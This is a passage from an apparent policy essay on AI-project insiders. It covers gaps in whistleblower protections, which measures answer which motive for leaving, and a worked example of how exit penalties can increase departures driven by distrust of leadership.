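The law's protection has large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Engineers who train models, board members and outside auditors may therefore not be covered. The protection also does not cover giving secrets to the press.

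Federal law adds some protection. The 2016 trade-secret statute gives immunity to anyone who confidentially discloses a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, forbids agreements that hinder people from reporting to it, and in 2024 whistleblowers asked it to investigate OpenAI's agreements on that ground. But building a dangerous AI system may not break any law, in which case neither rule does much to help insiders who report it.

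Existing law might not protect insiders who raise concerns about a government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* reports that nobody has tested whether current protections for federal employees cover dissent channels. The law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", but that is hard to prove about a system that does not exist yet. The proposal suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Much of the work would also be classified, and whistleblower laws generally do not protect people who give classified material to journalists.

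Laws that protect insiders who report to regulators weaken secrecy a little, but they probably reduce defection on balance. An insider who thinks a project is dangerous has few ways to act alone. One is to found a safer competitor. Another is to make a protected report, which doesn't give a competitor the project's methods but will appeal only to people who expect the regulator to act.

### Which measure answers which motive?

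The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on the cases and studies above. "Delays" means the measure postpones a departure, or the work that follows it, without changing the person's mind.

| Measure | Money | Distrust of leaders | Disagreement over research | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and bonuses | Strong, unless an outsider can pay more | Weak | Weak | Some |
| Non-competes and paid notice | Delays | Delays, may add to distrust | Delays | Delays |
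| Threats to vested equity | Some | Likely to backfire | Weak | Weak |
| Trade-secret lawsuits | Deter copying | Deter copying | Deter copying | Deter copying |
| Vetting and monitoring | Some | May add to distrust | Weak | Weak |
| Travel limits | Block moves abroad | Block moves abroad, may add to distrust | Block moves abroad | Block moves abroad |
| Dissent channel that can overrule leaders | None | Some | Strong for technical disputes | Some |
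| Own team, computing power and credit | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |

The last measure, often the simplest, is to provide hardware and let researchers take the credit, which may keep those who want to try a different method or be known for it. This uses computing power that the project could use elsewhere, and it works only if the project keeps its promise. Giving public credit is also harder for a secretive project.

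Distrust is the hardest motive to address, because most measures for keeping insiders depend on their believing what management says. Measures meant for people who want money can also increase distrust. In an invented example, each insider who leaves loses 40, counting forfeited shares and risk. Eight people have outside offers worth 50 to them, so they leave. Two more leave because they distrust the leadership so much that leaving is worth 120 to them. Three others are slightly uneasy and value leaving at 30, so they stay.

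The project now adds a penalty of 20 for anyone who leaves. The eight people with outside offers stay, because they would lose 60 by leaving and gain only 50, while the two who distrust the leadership still leave. If nothing else changed, the penalty would have cut departures from ten to two. But if the three uneasy people take it as a sign that the leaders have something to hide, and leaving becomes worth 65 to them, they leave too. Five people then leave instead of ten. All five leave out of distrust, so they have more reason than the eight with outside offers had to build a rival instead of taking a better-paid job.
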